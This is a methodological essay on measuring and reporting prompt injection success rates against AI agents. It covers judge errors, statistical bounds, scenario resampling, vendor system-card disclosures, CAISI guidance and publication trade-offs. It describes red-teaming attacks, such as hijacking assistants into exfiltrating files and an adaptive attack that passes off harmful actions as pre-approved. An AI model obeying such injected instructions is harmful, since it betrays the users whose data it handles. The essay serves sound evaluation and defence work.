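| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The formula is also inaccurate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Given the 3.1% rate for one attempt, it gives 38% for 15 attempts, almost twice the measured rate.

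Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but Gray Swan had expanded the test from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also begun running it with classifiers that pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. For Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded about as often on requests that stayed with the model as on those passed to Opus 4.8. The new scenarios and attacks are therefore probably the main reason for the increase, and July figures are not comparable with September ones.

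Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Even if those runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 0.3% to 2.4%. The rate also varied by setting. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a graphical interface, in 0.3% when it wrote code and in 0.0% when it used other tools.

Even the September figures don't cover Anthropic's latest model, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November.

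### When the judge is wrong

All these rates depend on a judge, either a person or a program, to decide which attacks worked. Precision and recall describe the judge's errors. Precision is the share of attacks flagged as successful that actually succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags.

In the tree search by Hofer and colleagues, the evaluator model, GPT-5 mini, caught every real success against GPT-5, but only 29.4% of the successes it flagged were real. The published success rates come from AgentDojo's programmatic checks instead.

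A judge's precision can still be misleading on its own. The evaluator model had higher precision on attacks against Qwen3-4B, but was much worse at recognising failed attacks there. The last two columns below follow from the reported precision and accuracy, given that recall was 100% in both cases.

| Victim | Precision | Accuracy | Attacks that really worked | Failed attacks flagged as successes |
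|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.4% | 85.9% | 6% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.3% | 53.1% | 51% | 97% |

Against Qwen3-4B, the evaluator model labeled nearly every attack a success, but about half of them worked, so about half of its labels were correct. It may overcount successes because the search keeps the injections that it scores highest, so by the end it is largely judging attacks that it has already scored highly.

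False alarms inflate the measured success rate most, proportionally, when the agent is robust. Suppose a judge correctly identifies every successful attack but also counts 15% of failed attacks as successes. If attacks succeed 50% of the time against one email assistant and 1% of the time against another, the measured rates will be 57.5% and about 16%. The measured rates differ by a factor of less than four, although the true rates differ by a factor of 50.

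Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If the judge flags a share *m* of all attacks, has recall *r* and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, the true rate is (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). For GPT-5, the evaluator model flagged about 20% of attacks, so the formula gives (0.20 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 6%. When successes are rare, a small error in *f* can change the result substantially. If *f* were 17% instead of 15%, the estimate would fall below 4%.

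False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent. If the attacker makes 200 attempts at a scenario and all of them fail, there is still an 87% chance that the judge will mark at least one as a success. An evaluator who reports the share of scenarios broken therefore needs a very reliable judge, or someone to confirm by hand at least one reported success in each scenario counted as broken.

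The evaluator has to read a random sample of the attempts that the judge scored as failures, because checking only the scored successes by hand won't reveal any that the judge missed.

When the evaluator model guides the search, its false alarms can make the agent look safer than it is. If the evaluator wrongly gives an injection a high score, the tree search can stop before finding one that works. Hofer and colleagues think a better-calibrated evaluator could make the attacks substantially more effective.

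Some errors come from mislabelled runs rather than from the judge. Anthropic's September card reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier runs of the Claude 5 models as "without thinking". A default setting had changed, which allowed the models to reason before answering. In the computer-use test, the rate for Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39% of attempts in July and 3.57% in September, after the correction. The September runs also passed some requests to Opus 4.8, so the mislabelling may not explain the whole difference. Reviewing the judge's verdicts wouldn't have exposed the mistake, since each verdict could be correct for the configuration that was actually run.

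### What a result of zero allows

A rate of zero is compatible with a range of true rates. Let *p* be the chance that the attacker breaks a scenario picked at random from some larger population. In *n* independent scenarios, it breaks none with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

After zero successes, the 95% upper limit is the true success rate above which a result of zero would occur less than 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 scenarios, all without a success.

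The zero for Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's July browser test came from 129 scenarios, so the upper limit is about 2.3% of scenarios. The Decoder points out that this zero holds only with auto mode on. Auto mode scans incoming content for injections and blocks dangerous actions. Without any safeguards, 3.70% of attack attempts succeeded, and attacks succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

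The attacker had ten attempts per scenario, and dividing 3 by all 1,290 attempts would give a limit of 0.23%. That would be justified only if ten attempts at one scenario were as informative as one attempt at each of ten scenarios. The results without safeguards show that they weren't, because about 48 successes came from 11 scenarios.

The result of zero also doesn't show that Opus 5 with auto mode is safer than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, one attempt out of 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8. One broken scenario in 129 gives an upper limit of about 3.6%, which is too close to Opus 5's upper limit of 2.3% to separate the two models.

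A zero is more convincing if the same attacks work when the defence is off. Otherwise, the attacks may have been bad or the test may have had a bug. Anthropic's test passes this check, but Opus 5 was vulnerable in only 11 scenarios without safeguards, so auto mode could make a difference only in those 11. No successes in 11 gives an upper limit of 24% on the attack success rate in such scenarios. The evidence from Opus 4.8 is much stronger, because auto mode reduced the number of broken scenarios from 81 to one.

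The calculation also assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what the agent will meet, and that future attackers will resemble the one in the test. Anthropic selected its browser scenarios, so the 2.3% doesn't directly apply to web pages in general. Its September card, which uses 110 browser environments, says the attacks were developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7. None succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, but that result covers only attacks developed on another model.

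A better attacker can succeed where a weaker one failed many times. In the September coding tests, the original version of Shade broke 7 of 40 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking on, and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 33. Gray Swan then trained a new version for longer and on more varied attacks. It broke 36 of the 40, including at least 29 of the 33 that the original had not broken. Based on the original's 200 failures, the rule of 3/*n* would have put the chance of success in any one of those 33 scenarios at no more than 1.5% per attempt, but the new version succeeded in 19.47% of its attempts overall.

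Anthropic describes the new version as a highly permissive test, not a representation of expected attackers, because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios. That is a fair warning about the absolute rates. It still doesn't justify concluding that a scenario is secure after 200 failed attempts, because Gray Swan had trained the original Shade on those scenarios too.

Some results of zero come from a filtered set of attempts. The new Shade succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.1, but every success came from requests that a cybersecurity classifier had passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may well be very robust, but the classifier may also have diverted the most dangerous requests before they reached it. For a user, the 56.87% is the relevant figure because it describes the whole system without its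 injection filters.

### The challenge with 6,000 failed emails

Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, discusses a much larger test that also had a result of zero. Fernando Irarrázaval set up an OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 and invited the public to try to make it leak a secret by email. Its instructions were never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere because of something in an email. After 6,000 attempts, nobody had obtained the secret. The challenge cost $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the account for receiving too many emails.

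If the emails were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 3/6,000, or 0.05% per email. This is a good result, and Willison takes it as a sign that training by the leading companies has made such attacks much harder. But a rate of 0.05% would still mean 500 successes in a million hostile emails. Willison advises against deploying an assistant where a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

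The emails came from about 2,000 people, and two emails from the same person are likely to share an idea. Counting people instead of emails gives a limit of 0.15%, for people like those who took part. Highly skilled attackers may be much rarer than that. If one person in 10,000 could break the assistant, a random group of 2,000 would include no such person about 82% of the time. Participants sent an average of only three emails each, so the challenge is better evidence of what many people's first ideas can achieve than of what one determined attacker could achieve in a month.

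The sample is even smaller for conclusions about other assistants. All 6,000 emails sought the same secret from one assistant with one set of instructions, so they effectively tested a single scenario. The same model did far worse in the test that VentureBeat reported, where it operated a graphical interface. Dana could take some reassurance from the challenge if her assistant used the same software, model and instructions. She could learn much less from it if her assistant also had to act on requests that arrive by email, because a rule against obeying emails would interfere with that work.

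Sending Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails to a weaker model would show how many were serious attacks. Zero successes from 3,000 emails that work on another model would be stronger evidence of security than zero successes from 6,000 untested emails.

### Why the scenario is the unit to resample

The same clustering widens the margin of error for any success rate. In the July browser test without safeguards, 3.70% of the 1,290 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7% to 4.7%. Treating the 129 scenarios as the independent units gives an interval of at least 1.6% to 5.8%, and a wider one if the successes were unevenly divided among the 11 broken scenarios. The 1,290 attempts therefore give no more precision than about 310 independent ones would.

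Adaptive attackers make this worse because each try builds on the last, so an early choice can determine the outcome of the whole series. If the attacker begins with a promising supplier's notice, most of its later tries may succeed, while a poor start can lead to 200 failures. Many searches also stop after the first success, so the number of tries depends on the results.

The bootstrap is a common way to obtain an interval that allows for this. With 129 scenarios, the evaluator picks 129 at random, allowing the same one to come up more than once, and keeps all the attempts for each scenario together. They recalculate the success rate, repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the rates. When comparing two agents on the same scenarios, the evaluator should use each selection for both agents, so that a selection with many easy scenarios raises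 both rates.

In Anthropic's September computer-use test, all five successes against Opus 5 came from one of 14 scenarios. If the evaluator resamples by scenario, drawing 14 at random with repeats, there is a 35% chance of leaving that one out, which gives a rate of 0%. If it is drawn three times, the rate is three times the reported 0.18%. The resulting interval runs from 0% to about 0.54%. A different choice of 14 scenarios could easily have produced no successes or many more, and resampling by attempt would hide this.

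The bootstrap can't estimate uncertainty when there are no successes, because every resample of 129 zeros contains only zeros. The evaluator then has to use the 3/*n* limit, where *n* is the number of scenarios.

Sometimes even the scenarios aren't independent. Hofer and colleagues built their 80 task pairs by combining five user tasks with four attacker goals in each of four domains, so there are only 20 user tasks and 16 attacker goals, and one easy goal can raise the success rate in five pairs. Their universal search also used the same wording in every pair, so one lucky search could affect all 80. Resampling the pairs would miss this variation between searches, which the evaluator can measure only by repeating the whole search several times.

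## What a report should state

Along with a confidence interval, a report should state which version of Dana's assistant the evaluator tested, how hard the attacker tried and what counted as a success. The interval shows only how far chance could have moved the success rate, and leaving out any of the other details makes a particular mistake possible.

| What to state | Mistake that readers could otherwise make |
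|---|---|
| Target: version, settings, harness and date of the test | Applying the rate to an assistant that the vendor has since changed |
| Stand-in victim, and how it differs from the target | Taking a rate measured on a sandbox copy for the live assistant's rate |
| Attacker: its model, its training and how often it refused | Crediting the assistant with resisting attacks that the attacker never wrote |
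| Feedback the attacker received | Assuming that a stranger would find the same attacks as quickly |
| Tries per scenario and total computing cost | Treating 500 cheap tries and 30 expensive ones as a weak attacker and a strong one, or the reverse |
| Stopping rule | Thinking that a search which stopped at its first success found every weakness |
| Scenarios, and how the evaluator chose them | Extending a good result in coding to email |
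| Judge, and its measured errors | Counting false alarms as break-ins, or missed thefts as resistance |
| Results with safeguards on and off | Crediting the model with protection from a filter that some users don't have |
| Transfer check, including attacks that failed in practice | Assuming that whatever failed on the copy would fail on the live assistant |
| Uncertainty, calculated by scenario | Ranking two assistants on a difference that chance could produce |
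| Whether the vendor also trained the agent against this attacker | Mistaking resistance to familiar attacks for resistance in general |

### Details that are easy to leave out

A report should state the model's settings as well as its name, because the name often isn't enough to identify the system tested. In Anthropic's July 2026 tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in coding scenarios succeeded 7.03% of the time with extended thinking, where the model reasons before it acts, and 17.44% without it. In the browser, attacks succeeded more often with thinking (31.5%) than without it (17.8%). A reader who doesn't know the setting can't tell whether the reported rate overestimates or underestimates the rate for their own use. Dziemian and colleagues turned thinking off for all but three of the 13 models in the Gray Swan competition, so their rates may not hold for the same models with thinking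 on.

How the hostile text arrives also matters. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in its system card. But Damianakis and Psounis cite a finding from the same card that training early versions of the model to recognise injections in tool results made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes. If Dana copies a supplier's email into the chat herself, a test in which the assistant opened the email with a tool may not apply.

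The success rate in the Gray Swan competition depends heavily on what counts as a try. Participants could send an attack to a model and see the response without submitting it, and judges scored only submitted attacks. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attacks sent, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, so the overall success rate was 3.2% of attacks sent or 12.8% of submissions. They count every attack sent as a try and state this definition, which lets readers convert between the two rates. Under that definition, a working attack counts as a failure if its author never submitted it.

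If a product has several levels of protection, a report should give results for each one, not just for safeguards on and off. Anthropic's browser test for Opus 5 compared no safeguards with auto mode in the software of Claude Cowork, one of the company's agent products. But Cowork always runs at least one safeguard, a set of probes that check incoming content for injections. A Cowork user who hasn't switched on auto mode therefore has a level of protection between the two that Anthropic tested, and the card gives no browser success rate for it.

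### How four disclosures compare

The table compares four sources on the items where they differ most: Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's December 2025 post about its Atlas browser agent, the Gray Swan competition paper and the AutoPI paper from November 2026.

| | Opus 5 card | Atlas post | Gray Swan competition | AutoPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Shade, plus attacks by professional red-teamers | An unnamed model trained by reinforcement learning | 464 people | Qwen3.6-35B, with no extra training |
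| Feedback | Not specified | The agent's full reasoning and actions | The agent's response, and a verdict on request | Pass or fail, and a transcript without hidden reasoning |
| Budget | 10 or 200 tries per scenario | Not given | Total tries per model | Tries per scenario and computing cost |
| Success rates | By try and by scenario, for coding, computer use and browsing | None | By try and by scenario | By scenario, for each number of tries |
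| Safeguards | Off and on | Not separated | Off | None, plus a replay against three defences |
| Margins of error | None for prompt injection | None | For the three kinds of agent | None in the main results |
| Link to training | Browser environments kept out of training; not stated for Shade | OpenAI trains the agent against the attacker | Labs received the attacks on their own models | The researchers trained no agent on the attacks |

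Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 is probably the most useful of the four to someone choosing a model, because it separates the results by setting. A single benchmark can give a very incomplete picture. In the card's summary, Anthropic highlights the lowest attack success rate yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark, but nearly 30% of the attacks in its own browser test succeeded when the model had no safeguards.

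In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also discloses several limits. It chose the 1,130 attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark because they transferred well between models. It warns that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't directly comparable, because that model was in the competition that produced the attacks. It also says that a live bug bounty for Opus 5 was still in preparation.

The card gives much less detail about the attacker. It doesn't name the earlier models Shade was trained against for the coding test. Because Shade wasn't trained against Opus 5, its success rate on Opus 5 partly reflects how well its attacks transfer from those models. The card also doesn't state how much computing power Shade's training took, or whether Anthropic trains its own models on Shade's attacks.

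Anthropic gives margins of error for its tests of conversations about elections in the same card, but not for prompt injection. Its tables mark the best scores in bold, with a note that the bolding does not account for the margin of error. Without intervals, some results are hard to interpret. For example, Shade broke 8 of the 40 coding scenarios against Mythos 5 without safeguards and 11 with the probes on. The probes are unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, and the success rate per try fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%. The three extra scenarios are more likely due to variation between runs.

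Dziemian and colleagues report intervals that are too narrow for most purposes. For agents that use tools, they give a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. They calculated this interval as if every try were independent, but the tries came from at most 18 scenarios, and a new set of scenarios could easily produce a rate far outside it.

The judges are a weak point in all four disclosures, because none of the main texts gives a measured error rate for the judge that decides success. In the competition, a language model scored concealment from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and an attack passed if every score was above 7. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. Anthropic used a program to check the browser attacks, and AutoPI relies on the checks built into its two benchmarks.

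OpenAI's post has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Anthropic's card. It describes the attacker in detail and says that OpenAI has released a newly trained version of the agent to all Atlas users. But it doesn't give success rates before and after this training, so readers can't tell how much safer the new version is. OpenAI's later paper on GPT-Red does report success rates, so the post shouldn't be treated as the company's current standard of disclosure.

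### Success at every budget

Damianakis and Psounis don't choose a single attempt budget for their comparison of attackers. They plot the share of scenarios that each attacker has broken after one try, two tries and so on. They also work out what each try costs in computing time, and mark the point on each curve where the attackers have used equal amounts. These are results for AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target:

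| Attacker | Broken on the first try | Broken at equal computing cost | Tries at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 42.6% | 84.1% | 41 |
| PIMiner | 31.9% | 57.3% | 32 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one template | 10.4% | 68.2% | 601 |
| AutoPI, full sweep | 10.4% | 42.9% | 529 |

On the first try, PIMiner broke about three times as many scenarios as AutoPI. At equal compute, AutoPI's template-rewriting version was ahead, even though it had used only about three quarters of its allowance. This is because PIMiner's attacker model writes about 10,000 tokens per try, so each try takes about 14 seconds of GPU time, compared with 0.6 seconds for AutoPI. A report that gave only the number of tries, or only the compute used, would support just one of these rankings.

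The curves were also still rising. When the researchers extended the rival attackers' runs to 100 tries, Climbing the Hill reached 87.4% and PIMiner 65.4%. Readers can use such a curve to find the rate at the number of tries that fits their own situation. If Dana's firm would block a sender after five suspicious emails, the rate at five tries is more relevant to a single sender than the rate at 500.

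Training costs are harder to include. Damianakis and Psounis measured one stage of training for the Climbing the Hill attacker and estimate that the full training takes about 78 hours of processor time on their hardware. They used the attacker its developers had released, which was trained against paid commercial models at an undisclosed cost. They therefore treat their figure as a lower bound, and the comparison probably favours Climbing the Hill.

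A success rate also doesn't show how varied the successful attacks were. Damianakis and Psounis classified each attacker's successful injections using a published catalogue of 34 techniques. Climbing the Hill's successful injections used 21 of them, and over 99% included a claim of authority. AutoPI's full sweep broke about half as many scenarios but succeeded with 31 techniques. The researchers recommend that evaluators report technique coverage alongside the success rate, and that benchmark developers state which techniques their attacks use.

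A report should state the attacker's stopping rule and the order in which it tries techniques, because both affect how often each technique is tried. AutoPI moves on to the next scenario after its first success, so later techniques have fewer chances to succeed. Damianakis and Psounis disclose this and describe the order. Without that information, a reader might conclude that the agent resists a technique that the attacker rarely tried.

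### Official guidance

CAISI drew four lessons from its own tests in a post on agent hijacking, first published in January 2025 and updated that December. It advises evaluators to keep improving shared test environments, adapt attacks to the system under test, examine each attacker goal separately and allow for repeated attempts. The advice is not binding.

A report should also give the success rate for each attacker goal, or at least for each level of harm. CAISI's 57% average for single attempts covered goals as different as sending a harmless email to a stranger and emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Stealing data succeeded less often than average but would do far more harm than a harmless email. Running a malicious program succeeded often and was also dangerous. For Dana, an average that mixes payroll theft with unwanted calendar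 entries would be nearly useless.

A report should state which version of the benchmark was used. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios, added new attacker goals, and published the improved version, so two evaluators who both used "AgentDojo" may have run different tests. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by naming version 1.2.2 and stating how many scenarios are missing from each run.

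The post doesn't ask evaluators to measure the judge's errors, give margins of error, state how much compute the attacker used or describe how the test environment differs from the product. A later post, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, repeats that security tests need to keep changing and argues that human competitions help with this, but it doesn't list what evaluators should disclose either.

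CAISI may issue more formal guidance. In a January notice in the Federal Register (2026), NIST cited CAISI's research on hijacking when describing the risks of AI agents. It gave companies, researchers and the public 60 days to submit examples and recommendations. According to CIO Dive, the replies were meant to help CAISI produce technical guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. CAISI develops voluntary standards with industry, so such guidelines would probably let companies decide what to publish.

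The UK AI Security Institute has contributed mainly through joint work, including CAISI's attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the design of the Gray Swan scenarios.

### Limits on publishing attacks

The most direct way to check a success rate is to rerun the attacks, but anyone who has the text of the attacks can also use them on real users. An attack that works on Dana's assistant stays dangerous until the vendor fixes the weakness, and it may still work on other assistants after that.

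As a compromise, Gray Swan gave different groups access to different material. Anyone can download the scenarios, the software that runs them, and 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen3 VL but on none of the closed models. Each participating lab received the attacks on its own models and on open models, and the UK institute and CAISI received everything. Outsiders can also ask Gray Swan to run the full benchmark for them.

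This seems a reasonable balance, but the public sample is a poor basis for checking the main results. It contains fewer than 4% of the 2,679 attacks in the benchmark, and Gray Swan chose them because they don't work on the strongest models. An evaluator who replays them on a Claude or GPT model should expect a success rate near zero, which would show very little about that model's security. The attacks are more useful for checking that the software works and for testing weaker open models.

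The sample also carries some risk. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once on each model, so some of the 95 might succeed on a closed model if someone repeated them. The compromise also protects users of closed models more than users of Qwen, whose weaknesses are now public.

Damianakis and Psounis released their code, settings and every injection that AutoPI generated. They point out that companies can change or withdraw a model, after which nobody can repeat the original test. Other researchers can still examine the techniques in the injections and run them on later models. The risk is that some of the injections, though only a few, worked on Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent commercial model.

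Keeping an attacker private also makes it harder for other researchers to compare attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found no public code for GPT-Red or for the search attack that Nasr and colleagues used, so their comparison leaves out both attacks, and readers can't tell whether AutoPI would beat them.

An evaluator who can't publish the attacks can still publish the scenarios, the judge's code, the verdict on every try and a general description of the techniques. An outside institute with access to the attack texts could then rerun a sample. The evaluator can also wait for a fix before publishing the attacks. OpenAI, for example, published a demonstration of the resignation-letter attack after using it to strengthen Atlas.

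### Wording the conclusion

Complete details don't help much if the headline claims too much. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of careful wording. It studies out-of-band defences, which don't rely on the model to recognise hostile text. Instead, a separate program checks each action against a set of rules before the agent can carry it out. If Dana's assistant tried to send the payroll file to an outside address, for example, a rule against sending attachments to such addresses could block it.

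Progent, the system tested, limits which tools an agent can use and what details it can pass to them. The check applies its rules mechanically, but a language model writes those rules and can change them while the agent works. The adaptive attack targeted this model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved.

The agent used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and worked on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo domains. The table gives averages over three runs.

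| Domain | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Narisetty and colleagues do not conclude that Progent withstands adaptive attacks. They write that the result is "consistent with, but does not establish" the idea that defences like Progent are harder for an adaptive attacker to beat than defences that try to detect hostile text.

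This caution is justified. The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, perhaps because the polite disguise meant for the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The low success rate could therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The evaluation used only one handwritten template on one small model, and it included no attacks that stay entirely within the actions Progent allows. The workspace results aren't evidence for Progent, because the attacks failed there even without a defence.

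Narisetty and colleagues also report that, under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of user tasks without the Progent defence and 27.1% with it. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

The margins of error show only that the result is repeatable on the tasks tested. The mean for the adaptive attack varied by only 0.04 percentage points between runs, but each run used the same tasks and settings that left little room for variation. A different set of eight tasks per domain could give quite different rates.

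### Rewriting a claim about the email assistant

Suppose the vendor of Dana's assistant announces: "Testing proves that our assistant is secure against prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 0%." The evaluator had tested a sandbox copy with one attacker, so "secure" claims far more than the test could show, and the 0% lacks a number of scenarios or tries. Here is a version that the invented evidence would support:

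> In November 2026, an automated attacker tried to make a sandbox copy of version 4.2 of the assistant send confidential files to an outsider. It made 50 tries in each of 60 office email scenarios written by the evaluator, and none succeeded. The attacker was an open language model that could see the copy's replies and tool calls but not its hidden reasoning. It had broken the previous version in 14 of the same scenarios, and the vendor had not trained the assistant against this attacker. The copy ran without the vendor's mail filter. A program judged every try, and a person who read 200 of the failures found no missed successes. The evaluator also sent 100 randomly chosen emails from the test to an account on the live assistant, and none succeeded. The results are consistent with this attacker breaking between 0% and about 5% of scenarios like these. They do not establish how well the assistant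 would resist a stronger attacker, a longer series of attempts or instructions hidden in shared documents.
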